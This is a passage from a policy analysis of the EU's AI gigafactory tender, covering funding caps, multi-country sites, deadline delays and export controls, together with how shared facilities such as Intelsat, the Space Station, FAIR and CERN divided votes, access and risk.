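The purchase probably also buys less computing than a contribution to the equipment would. At an assumed price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, €400 million buys 200 million hours over five years. That equals about 4,600 H100s running continuously, or 11% of the smallest of the large projects. If the public buyers had instead paid for 34% of the equipment, they would have received 34% of the computing time under Article 12b. The purchase buys less because the hourly price also covers profit and the running costs that the consortium would otherwise have paid itself.

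For a large project, 60% of the public time is for a managed platform on which users develop their own models, and 40% is for ready-made AI services. A government that wants to train a large model could ask for its hours in one block (11% of the year is about 42 days on the whole machine). However, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide such a block, even though training large models is the kind of work that most justifies a machine of this size.

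### What the 17% cap requires

The tender advertises up to €1 billion of EU money for each large project over both phases. The cap means that the project must spend at least

€1 billion / 0.17 ≈ €5.9 billion

on computing equipment to receive the full amount. For a medium project, the maximum of €500 million requires €2.9 billion of equipment.

EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory would cost €4–5 billion or more. Even if a €5 billion facility spent its whole budget on equipment, the EU could give it only €850 million. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion, of which about $24 billion is computing hardware. At the same rates, a 150-megawatt site would cost $5.7 billion and contain $3.6 billion of hardware, so a more realistic limit on the EU's contribution is 17% of that, or about $0.6 billion. The tender also counts software, the racks' own cooling and power supply,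 and a fibre link to the internet as equipment, which would raise the limit a little, though probably not to €1 billion.

The cap limits EU funding even more for a project that builds only the minimum. Under the tender's scoring, fewer than 12,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips provide the 40,000 H100-equivalents required for the first phase. At the prices in the CERN for AI plan, the chips and their connections would cost about €0.5 billion, so the EU could pay at most about €90 million of the advertised €200 million. Equipment prices would have to more than double before a minimum-sized project could claim the full sum. A consortium that wants the full €200 million will have to build a much larger machine than the rules require and find customers for it.

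For the whole programme of seven projects, the EU's maximum contribution is €5 billion, which requires €29.4 billion of computing equipment. But the Commission speaks of about €30 billion of total investment, including at least €20 billion of private money, which leaves almost nothing for buildings. At Epoch AI's proportions, seven projects that used the full EU amount would cost about €47 billion. The EU will therefore spend less than its maximum unless companies invest far more than the Commission's minimum.

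### Sites in several countries

Article 12b allows a gigafactory to have sites in more than one country, provided that a single consortium operates them as one technical system with very fast links. Each country can have only one eligible site, and at least one site has to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents in the second phase. A second site can supply the rest of the capacity needed to qualify as a large project, so 75,000 in one country and 50,000 in another would be enough.

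The tender also sets out how the EU's money is divided. If two sites in different countries reach full scale, each gets half. If only one does, the sites share the money in proportion to their accelerators. In EuroHPC's example, one site has 40,000 accelerators in the first phase and the other has 10,000, so they receive €160 million and €40 million. The smaller site must do something essential for the main one, such as providing backup or sharing its workload.

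Each state pays only for the site on its own territory, according to EuroHPC's answers before the call. Each host is also responsible to the EU only for the money it receives. If a small site failed, the EU could not ask the other hosts to repay that site's share. The consortium's members would still have to agree on who covers their own losses.

These rules will matter for AI Gigafactory Northern, a Nordic-Baltic consortium that five companies announced on 16 November 2026. The founders are Nokia, the Swedish telephone company Telia, the British cloud company Nscale, the Finnish cloud company Verda and the Estonian power systems maker Skeleton Technologies. Nokia's *European technology leaders form AI Gigafactory Northern consortium* (2026) lists planned sites at Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, and one in Sweden whose location the companies have not chosen.

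ETN's *Nokian tekoälytehdas tarvitsee muutakin kuin GPU-tehoa* points out that the consortium has not published the capacity, cost or construction schedule. Suppose, for illustration, that Oulu starts with 40,000 accelerators, Sweden with 10,000, and Estonia and Latvia with 5,000 each. If the project qualified for the full €200 million, the EU would buy €133 million of time in Finland, €33 million in Sweden and about €17 million in each Baltic state. Each government would at least match the amount for its own site. Latvia could take part in a very large project for about €17 million over five years. That is a modest sum, though more than any LUMI partner except Finland paid.

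The small sites would add less to the bid's score. When EuroHPC scores a project's size, it counts only full-scale sites. In one of its examples, a project has three sites with 100,000, 150,000 and 20,000 GPUs, and EuroHPC scores its size as 250,000 GPUs. A spread-out project can make up for this by showing that it supports more national research and business communities, which EuroHPC scores separately.

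All four host countries have signed the joint procurement agreement, but Agence Europe names only Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland as participants in the medium-sized competition. The consortium will therefore probably have to bid for a large project if it wants public money for all four sites.

Nokia's role shows why the safeguards on suppliers matter. Nokia would be both a founder of the consortium and the supplier of the network that joins its sites, and a project with four distant sites needs more network equipment than one with a single campus. The design may still be sound, and the consortium argues that several sites would give it access to more clean electricity and make it less dependent on any one location. But ETN notes that spreading the machines over four countries does not by itself allow them to train one model together, for the technical reasons in the previous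 section. An independent engineer should check whether the design suits the planned work before the governments commit their money.

### Three postponements

EuroHPC originally expected to publish the call in February 2026 or later, and at one stage planners hoped to choose the sites by the end of 2025. The competition opened in July, with a deadline of 12 November for both sizes. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported a postponement to 3 December after no bids had arrived. The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline proves little, since companies often submit large tenders at the last moment.

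On 5 November, EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for medium projects a second time, to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. The regulation had required those commitments before the call opened, although EuroHPC had said it would accept provisional ones from states whose budgets were not ready.

On 25 November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for large projects again, to 30 December. This time it wanted to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction the same year.

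Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the delay was very regrettable. According to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), she explained that the projects cost billions and member states had asked for more time to arrange funding and contracts. She hoped work would begin within a year. DN's *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reports that she also said national parliaments have to approve the money in their normal budget cycles.

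Her explanation is plausible, and the problem is a general one with matched funding. The EU had its first-phase money ready, but a project can't use it until at least one government has found an equal amount. The large competition will close 48 days later than planned. At the rate given earlier, the world's largest AI data centre would grow by about 17% in that time.

Some governments have used the time to improve their bids. ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports that on 26 November Portugal declared its bid a project of national strategic interest and guaranteed it a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical capacity. That should be ample for the 150 megawatts of computing that a large site needs. The connection doesn't count towards the matching contribution, which Portugal must still provide in cash.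 Portugal has also been negotiating a joint bid with Spain, whose own consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

### Doubts about customers and the second phase

The public buyers will use only a small part of each gigafactory, so the consortia need other customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays interviews with three participants in the process who had become sceptical of the business model. They worried mainly that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. Deutsche Telekom, which is considering a joint bid, is also wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

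Virkkunen could point to strong early interest, as the Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 77, for 60 locations. But those came from organisations that wanted to build gigafactories, so they are weak evidence of how many companies want to rent one. The rise in chip rents during 2026 is better evidence of demand, although it doesn't show that customers would choose a new European site over an established American cloud provider.

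The tender allows the consortia to rent capacity to large cloud companies, including foreign ones, which can then sell their own services from the site. EuroHPC exempts these services from most of its rules on European control, though it still requires screening of the users. A contract with an American cloud company could make a gigafactory profitable, but it would weaken the case for spending public money on European independence.

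The tender's definition of equipment includes storage, networks and software as well as AI chips, so another complaint that Fakti.bg relays, that public money covers only the chips, is less convincing. The critics are right, however, that governments will pay much less than 34% of the whole cost. Based on Epoch AI's proportions, 34% of the cost of computing hardware is about a fifth of a site's capital cost.

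The other complaint is that the rules split computing equally between training models and using them, whereas demand is about 30% for training and 70% for use. The equal split applies only to the computing time that public authorities buy from medium projects, and the consortium can sell the rest as it likes. EuroHPC may also adjust the mix by up to 10% in the first contract and more freely in later ones.

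The doubts about the second phase are better founded. The EU's current budget contains €1 billion for the gigafactories, which pays for the first phase of all seven. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which governments have not yet agreed. The states' contributions to the second phase are also only indicative. Yet every bidder must present a binding plan for reaching 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents.

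EuroHPC has limited this risk to some extent. A consortium's 12 months to expand begin only when the new money is available, so it would not have to buy the additional chips without public support. It would still have to choose a site with enough land and power for the full machine, and might end up paying for a grid connection it only half uses. A cautious investor would probably judge the project on the first phase alone and treat the second as an option. On that view, a large project depends on €400 million of public purchases, and Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, is right to contrast the €1 billion the EU has committed with the headline figure of €30 billion.

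The Commission's answer to investors is that even a partial public commitment makes private money easier to raise. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes the joint purchase as a strong public anchor for much larger private investment. This argument is sound in principle because a guaranteed customer reduces the risk that the facility will go unused. It would be stronger if the guarantee covered more than about a tenth of the capacity.

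### Buying the chips from America

When the Commission launched the tender, it announced letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, following a trade deal between the EU and the United States. The letters are meant to ensure that the consortia can get the hardware they need. A letter of intent is useful during a shortage, but it normally doesn't fix a price or delivery date, and it can't prevent the US government from restricting exports. With three companies involved, the consortia at least have some choice of supplier.

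EuroHPC hopes to reduce the dependence gradually. It expects each gigafactory to run a European-controlled set of software within four years of opening, and encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase if the chips are good enough. Gigafactories can probably switch software on that schedule, but a consortium that has to compete for customers will not buy slower chips just because they are European.

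European leaders have become more open about the risk. At a conference in Paris in early December 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that eight large European companies jointly pledged there to work on AI projects. In one of these, the French AI developer Mistral and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, will develop European computing capacity. Their project is separate from the gigafactory tender and, if it goes ahead, may compete with the gigafactories for European customers.

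## Dividing access, votes and risk among contributors

Once the members have valued their contributions, they have to decide what each member gets in return. The most obvious return is access time. A member can also get part ownership of the facility, which matters when the members sell old hardware or license a model they have trained, and votes on the budget, large contracts and new members.

Access, votes and ownership don't have to be divided in the same way. Germany pays CERN about 120 times as much as Estonia does, but each has one vote in the Council. LUMI's partners receive computing time in proportion to their payments, although EuroHPC owns the machine. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on how middle powers could build their own frontier AI, proposes a second tier of countries that would pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights. That would suit a government that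 mainly wants computing time, as long as the full members can't vote to reduce its access.

### How voting rules change who can block a decision

Suppose A gives 45% of the contributions, B 30%, C 15% and D 10%. The table shows how four voting rules would work.

| Rule | Smallest groups that can pass a decision | Smallest groups that can block one |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in proportion to contributions, more than half needed | A and any other member; or B, C and D | A and any other member; or B, C and D |
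| Votes in proportion to contributions, two-thirds needed | A and B; or A, C and D | A alone; B and C; or B and D |
| One vote each, more than half needed | Any three members | Any two members |
| Double majority: more than half of the members, with two-thirds of the contributions | A and any two others | A alone; or any two others |

Allocating votes in proportion to contributions doesn't give members proportional influence. Under a simple majority rule, B pays three times as much as D but has no more influence, because either can form a majority with A, and all three smaller members must agree to win without A. Raising the threshold to two-thirds gives A a veto and makes B more powerful than C or D.

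If each member has one vote, C and D can together block a decision although they pay only a quarter of the cost, and B, C and D can spend A's money against its wishes. The double majority prevents that, but it also makes deadlock more likely than any other rule in the table does, which would be a serious problem for urgent chip orders. The members could require a double majority only to approve the budget and admit new members, and let the managers place orders within an approved budget.

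### Intelsat's shares and votes

Intelsat sold satellite capacity, which is more like computing time than what CERN provides. The United States and its allies set it up in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Its members invested capital, paid for the capacity they used and received a return on their investment.

The permanent rules took effect in 1973. The Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus' *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας Αναφορικά με το Διεθνή Οργανισμό Τηλεπικοινωνιών* (1998) reprints the English text of the operating agreement, which ties each member's investment to its use:

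investment share = member's daily usage charges / all members' daily usage charges.

Intelsat recalculated the shares every March based on the previous six months of use. Every member had to hold at least 0.05%, even if it used nothing. A member could ask for a smaller increase than its use implied, but only if others agreed to take larger shares.

When shares changed, members paid each other through Intelsat. If V is the original cost of Intelsat's assets minus depreciation and debts, a member whose share rose paid

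payment = V × (new share − old share).

For example, if V was $400 million, a member whose share rose from 5% to 7% paid $8 million, which went to members whose shares had fallen. Heavy users therefore had to take over part of the investment from members that used less.

This would fix a weakness of CERN's income-based formula, under which a large economy might pay for computing time it can't use. But Intelsat's telephone traffic was fairly steady, whereas an AI team might use half a facility for two months and very little for the rest of the year, so an AI facility would need to average use over several years. It would also need a valuation that follows the price of chips, instead of one based on original cost like Intelsat's.

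Votes on Intelsat's board roughly followed investment shares, but the agreement that founded Intelsat (1971) limited the power this gave the largest member. No governor could cast more than 40% of the board's votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. An important decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors regardless of their voting weight. A governor with 40% could keep a decision from passing the first test, because the others had only 60%, but needed three allies to keep it from passing the second.

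In the four-member example, a similar alternative would let any three members pass a decision that had failed to win two-thirds of the weighted votes. A would lose its veto, but A and B could still pass decisions together without C and D.

Small members had other protections. They could combine their shares to qualify for a seat on the board, and up to five regional groups could have seats however little they had invested. Governments also met in one assembly and their telecommunications operators in another, each with one vote per member. The operators' assembly set general rules on capacity and charges, so the largest investors couldn't set those rules alone.

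### The American position, and proposals to copy Intelsat

The United States had much more power under the interim agreement of 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts its initial share at 60.1% of the votes, because it was the largest user of international telephone services. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes, and all the founders gave up votes in proportion. Forethought says that the American share could therefore never fall below 50.5%. (A start of 60.1% would actually allow it to fall to 49.9%, so the first figure is probably slightly too low.)

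The allies still had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus 12.5% of the votes from other members. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the threshold fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision for 60 days but could not block it on their own after that. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

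Intelsat bought through open international tenders and chose the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. The operating agreement allowed exceptions for emergencies, small purchases and products with only one supplier or very few. Even under the last exception, Intelsat had to give each available supplier an equal chance to bid. If an AI facility copied these rules, that exception might cover its accelerators, by far its largest purchase.

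Forethought cites Intelsat as evidence that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, five years after it began, and Forethought argues that both the United States and its allies gained more than they would have if the Americans had acted alone. It doesn't claim that Intelsat's model is clearly better than CERN's. It also acknowledges that satellites have lower stakes and less important military uses than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at nearly all economically useful mental work.

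Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* turns the idea into a detailed proposal with draft treaty text. The proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes. Its two main aims are to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI and to prevent any single country from using it to become a dictatorship. A 52% share is consistent with the second aim only if important decisions also need votes from other members, as they did at Intelsat.

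A reader commenting online on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading. Intelsat's members had free access to its technical information, but giving every member of an AI facility a copy of a model's weights would be a much greater concession. The facility would therefore have to separate the right to use a model from the right to hold its weights.

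Intelsat's financial rules are easier to copy than the political conditions in which it began. The United States started Intelsat with a large technical lead and wanted allies for Cold War reasons. No member of a group of middle powers has such a lead, but the group could still adjust its members' shares according to use.

### How the Space Station's partners exchange services

The partners in the International Space Station give each other hardware and services in return for fixed rights of use. Russia keeps full use of the modules it supplies. The other four partners divide shared resources such as electricity and crew time under 1998 agreements.

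| Partner | Shared resources | Space in Europe's Columbus laboratory | Space in Japan's Kibo laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Japan | 12.8% | None | 51% |
| Europe | 8.3% | 51% | None |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Europe and Japan give up nearly half of their own laboratories in return for power, transport and other services from the United States. Canada, which has no laboratory, receives its share in return for the station's robotic arm. The partners also divide the common running costs in the proportions shown in the second column, but they try to avoid cash payments. Europe covered much of its share with five cargo flights, and it built two connecting modules for NASA in return for the launch of its Columbus laboratory on the Space Shuttle.

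An AI facility could use the same method. A host might keep 51% of the time on a data hall it built and give the rest to partners that supplied its chips and network. With fixed percentages, members don't have to recalculate shares every year, but the shares don't change when a partner needs less access or its contribution loses value. Members would find that harder to accept for chips, which last five years, than for a laboratory module, which lasts for decades.

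Exchanges can also make partners dependent on each other. From the Space Shuttle's retirement in 2011 until 2020, only Russian Soyuz capsules could carry crews to the International Space Station. The price NASA paid for a seat rose to more than $80 million, roughly four times the mid-2000s price.

### Why some contributions give more leverage than others

A member's leverage depends on what the others would lose if it stopped contributing. Let R be the price of replacing its contribution, D the monthly loss while the facility waits, and t the number of months until the replacement works. Then

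loss to the other members = R + D × t.

Suppose a member of a one-gigawatt facility withdraws a cooling system that would cost $1.5 billion to replace. By Epoch AI's figures, idle servers cost about $425 million a month. If the replacement takes a year, the other members lose $1.5 billion on the cooling system and about $5.1 billion on idle servers, or about $6.6 billion in total. If the member instead withholds $1.5 billion in cash, and the facility can borrow or use a reserve, the others lose little more than the $1.5 billion.

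The member that supplied the cooling could therefore demand far more than its contribution was worth. Its leverage is greatest after the others have installed their equipment and before a second supplier is ready. A threat to withhold the cooling is less credible if the member also needs the facility, and it probably works only once, since the others will replace the cooling as soon as they can.

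### Russia's suspended contributions after 2022

The invasion of Ukraine tested how well European laboratories could manage without a large contributor. The hosts and their partners stopped cooperating with Russia, which had not withheld parts to win concessions, but the laboratories still had to replace what it had promised.

FAIR, a particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt, Germany, was the most exposed. Its Russian shareholder is the state nuclear company Rosatom. *Umgang mit Mehrkosten*, the German government's August 2023 answer to a parliamentary question, values Rosatom's 17.45% share at €252.8 million. Cramer's *Russia's invasion has upended the politics of Europe's largest research facilities* gives €178 million, which fits the 2005 prices used in FAIR's founding convention.

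The other European shareholders suspended cooperation with Russia in a joint statement three weeks after the invasion (FAIR, 2022). To comply with EU sanctions, FAIR cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers of accelerator and experimental components. The German government classified the list of missing parts and the size of the funding gap, so the full cost isn't public. FAIR reports that it can obtain every necessary component without Russia and is buying the replacements mainly in Europe. FAIR (2023) said the purchases were on schedule for deadlines in 2027 and 2028.

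Germany also provided most of the money that kept construction going. *Council decides about progress of the FAIR project* (2023), from GSI, the laboratory that will host FAIR, reports that the federal government and the state of Hesse added about €518 million, raising the budget to €3.3 billion. This money covered cost overruns in general, not just the shortfall from Russia's absence. If the members had split it in proportion to their shares, Rosatom would have owed about €90 million.

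The other partners had no legal duty to pay for overruns. Bundesregierung's *Umgang mit den Mehrkosten* lists confirmed promises of €42.5 million from Romania, Slovenia and Finland by March 2024, of which they had paid €11.7 million. Russia had paid nothing towards FAIR's overruns, and Germany had ruled out talks with it. Poland had offered €43.2 million if FAIR went ahead with a particular experiment. GSI's *Important decisions on the commissioning of the FAIR facility* (2025) reports that Poland later confirmed an additional contribution. A member can evidently gain some leverage from cash too, if the facility needs more than the members originally promised.

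Russia's absence is only one of FAIR's problems. heise online's *Particle accelerator FAIR* reports that a major fire has delayed trial operation and gives a newer cost estimate of about €4.3 billion. Nobody outside the project can say how much of the delay or extra cost comes from replacing Russian parts.

European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, was in a better position because it had opened in 2017. Russia had agreed to pay 23.1% of the construction cost, or €250 million, more than any other country except Germany. Part of that money had filled an earlier gap. Banks (2011), in *Funding shortfall hits European X-ray laser facility*, reported that other countries had reduced their contributions by €150 million, and that Russia had offered to cover €50 million of this while Germany was expected to pay most of the rest. After the invasion, Science|Business reported that Russia remained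 a member while collaboration was frozen. T-invariant's *Non-free laser on free electrons* describes how Russian scientists lost access to the machine.

CERN lost smaller amounts. Brüning (2022) reported that cancelling Russian agreements, which were already badly delayed, cut in-kind contributions to the upgrade of CERN's main collider from about CHF 129 million to CHF 95 million. SWI swissinfo.ch puts the extra money CERN must raise for the upgrade at CHF 40 million, about 3% of the member states' annual contributions. The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024) reports that other member states will cover the gap.

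These cases suggest that a rich host can replace most parts if other manufacturers can make them and the project can wait. Removing the departing member is harder. CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, but independent lawyers found no legal grounds for excluding Rosatom from FAIR. Nilsson (2026) still listed Rosatom as one of FAIR's nine shareholders in April 2026. An AI facility could avoid this problem by naming sanctions and prolonged default as grounds for suspending a member's votes and buying back its share.

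### What the host controls

The host can stop the facility without withdrawing its contribution, because it controls the grid connection and its police and courts have authority over the site. In 2022, CERN shut down its accelerators two weeks early to help the French electricity network through an energy crisis. That step was voluntary and reasonable, but a similar request would be much more disruptive for an AI facility serving millions of users. At ITER, the French nuclear regulator halted assembly over safety concerns, and the seven members could not overrule it by vote.

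Treaties can limit some of this authority. Intelsat had its headquarters in Washington, and its agreement provided for tax exemptions and immunity from legal process. But its most valuable property was in orbit, where no host could physically reach it or cut off its power.

The other members of an AI facility also have some leverage over the host. If computing equipment lasts about five years, a host that seizes the site will soon need new chips, which the others may refuse to fund. But seizure would permanently give it any model weights stored there. The members could keep the weights encrypted and divide the keys among several countries, so that the host couldn't restart the model on its own after a shutdown. This wouldn't protect a model that was already running. A second site with a copy of the weights would keep a basic service available, but the weights could leak from there too.

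### American export controls

The United States can restrict the supply of chips even if it isn't a member. American rules still apply to accelerators after their first sale, so a country that sends American chips to another member's site may need a US licence. The requirement depends on the type of chip, the destination and the user, including where the user's parent company is based. A member may therefore own thousands of accelerators that it can't legally give to its partners or move to their sites.

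The US government has often changed its chip export rules. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 close allies import chips without a national limit, while most other countries would normally have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years. The 18 included Finland and Sweden but not Estonia or Latvia, and companies now want to build a single gigafactory across all four countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

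Licences and individual agreements have become more important since then. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In January 2026, the department began considering sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case.

Export controls can also apply to finished models. Leicht reports that in June 2026 the US government used them to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons, and that users in allied countries lost access as a side effect. Leicht also expects Washington to offer individual countries data centres and exemptions from export controls if they leave a rival coalition. This is commentary rather than evidence of an offer, but any member that depends on American chips would value such an exemption.

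Chips already installed would keep running after a ban on new exports, but if the facility replaces a fifth of its chips each year, it would lose about a fifth of its original capacity in the first year and more afterwards. It might lose software support sooner. Members can reduce the damage by ordering early and keeping spare parts. They could also require any member that donates chips to get the necessary licences before it receives credit.

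### Remedies and their limits

A *reserve fund* covers the immediate cost of replacing a contribution. Germany in effect acted as FAIR's reserve, which kept construction going but left one government waiting for the others to repay it. A shared AI facility should collect its reserve in advance, while members are still competing to look committed. Even a large reserve can't replace chips if the US government blocks their export.

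*Step-in rights* let the managers buy or finish a part that a member has failed to deliver. FAIR used this remedy in 2024, when its council authorised the managers to spend up to €15 million on cooling equipment that Poland had promised and €2 million on power cables that India had promised, according to PKF Fasselt's audit report, *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2024*. The two sums equal about 6% of FAIR's investment that year. The managers needed a council decision for each purchase, which an automatic right to replace late parts would make unnecessary.

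Managers also need drawings, software and spare parts to take over someone else's equipment. The Space Station agreement requires Canada, if it withdraws, to hand these over to the United States, because the station depends on Canada's robotic arm. The members of an AI facility could deposit such documents with a third party before installing any custom equipment.

*Loss of access* gives members a reason to deliver on time, but the penalty may be too small. In the earlier example of a cooling system that arrives six months late, the idle servers cost about $2.6 billion. If the member that promised it has 10% of the access time, losing that time for the same six months costs it only about $0.4 billion. A longer suspension would be a stronger deterrent, but it would have little effect on a member that has already decided to leave, and scientists who had no part in the decision would suffer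 most.

Intelsat automatically suspended a member's rights if it was three months late with a capital payment, but the member still had to meet its obligations. After another three months, the board could ask the other members to treat it as having withdrawn. This procedure suits an AI facility well because the first penalty applies without a vote.

*Exit payments* are what a departing member gets back. An Intelsat member could leave with three months' notice but lost its votes as soon as it gave notice. It received its investment share of Intelsat's assets, net of depreciation and debts, but still had to fund its part of contracts Intelsat had already approved. Under the same rule, a member with a 10% share in an AI facility with net assets of €6 billion would receive €600 million. Intelsat spread these payments over the period in which the remaining members recovered their own capital,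 so it didn't have to pay a large sum at once.

Intelsat could make these payments from its revenue, but a facility that gives its computing time to researchers would not have that revenue. Leicht instead recommends that members irrevocably commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure they contribute. That would protect the project from defections, but cautious governments might refuse to join. A reasonable compromise would be to repay a member slowly and only from money that a new member pays for its share.

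Having a second supplier shortens the wait for a replacement. This works well for cooling equipment and standard servers, and FAIR's European purchases show that it can work for some specialised parts. But buying from both Nvidia and AMD does not protect against American export controls, because both companies must obey them.

*One manager with authority over the design* can keep any member from becoming irreplaceable, for example by rejecting a cooling system that only one firm can repair. ITER suffered from not having such a manager because its central organization was weak. At Intelsat, the American company COMSAT managed the system during its rapid construction, but it also represented the United States on the governing committee, which gave the other members good reason to distrust it. The permanent agreement transferred management to a Director General who answered to the board. An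 AI facility could start with a manager who answers to its board and controls technical standards, acceptance tests and replacement orders, while the members decide the budget and who may join.
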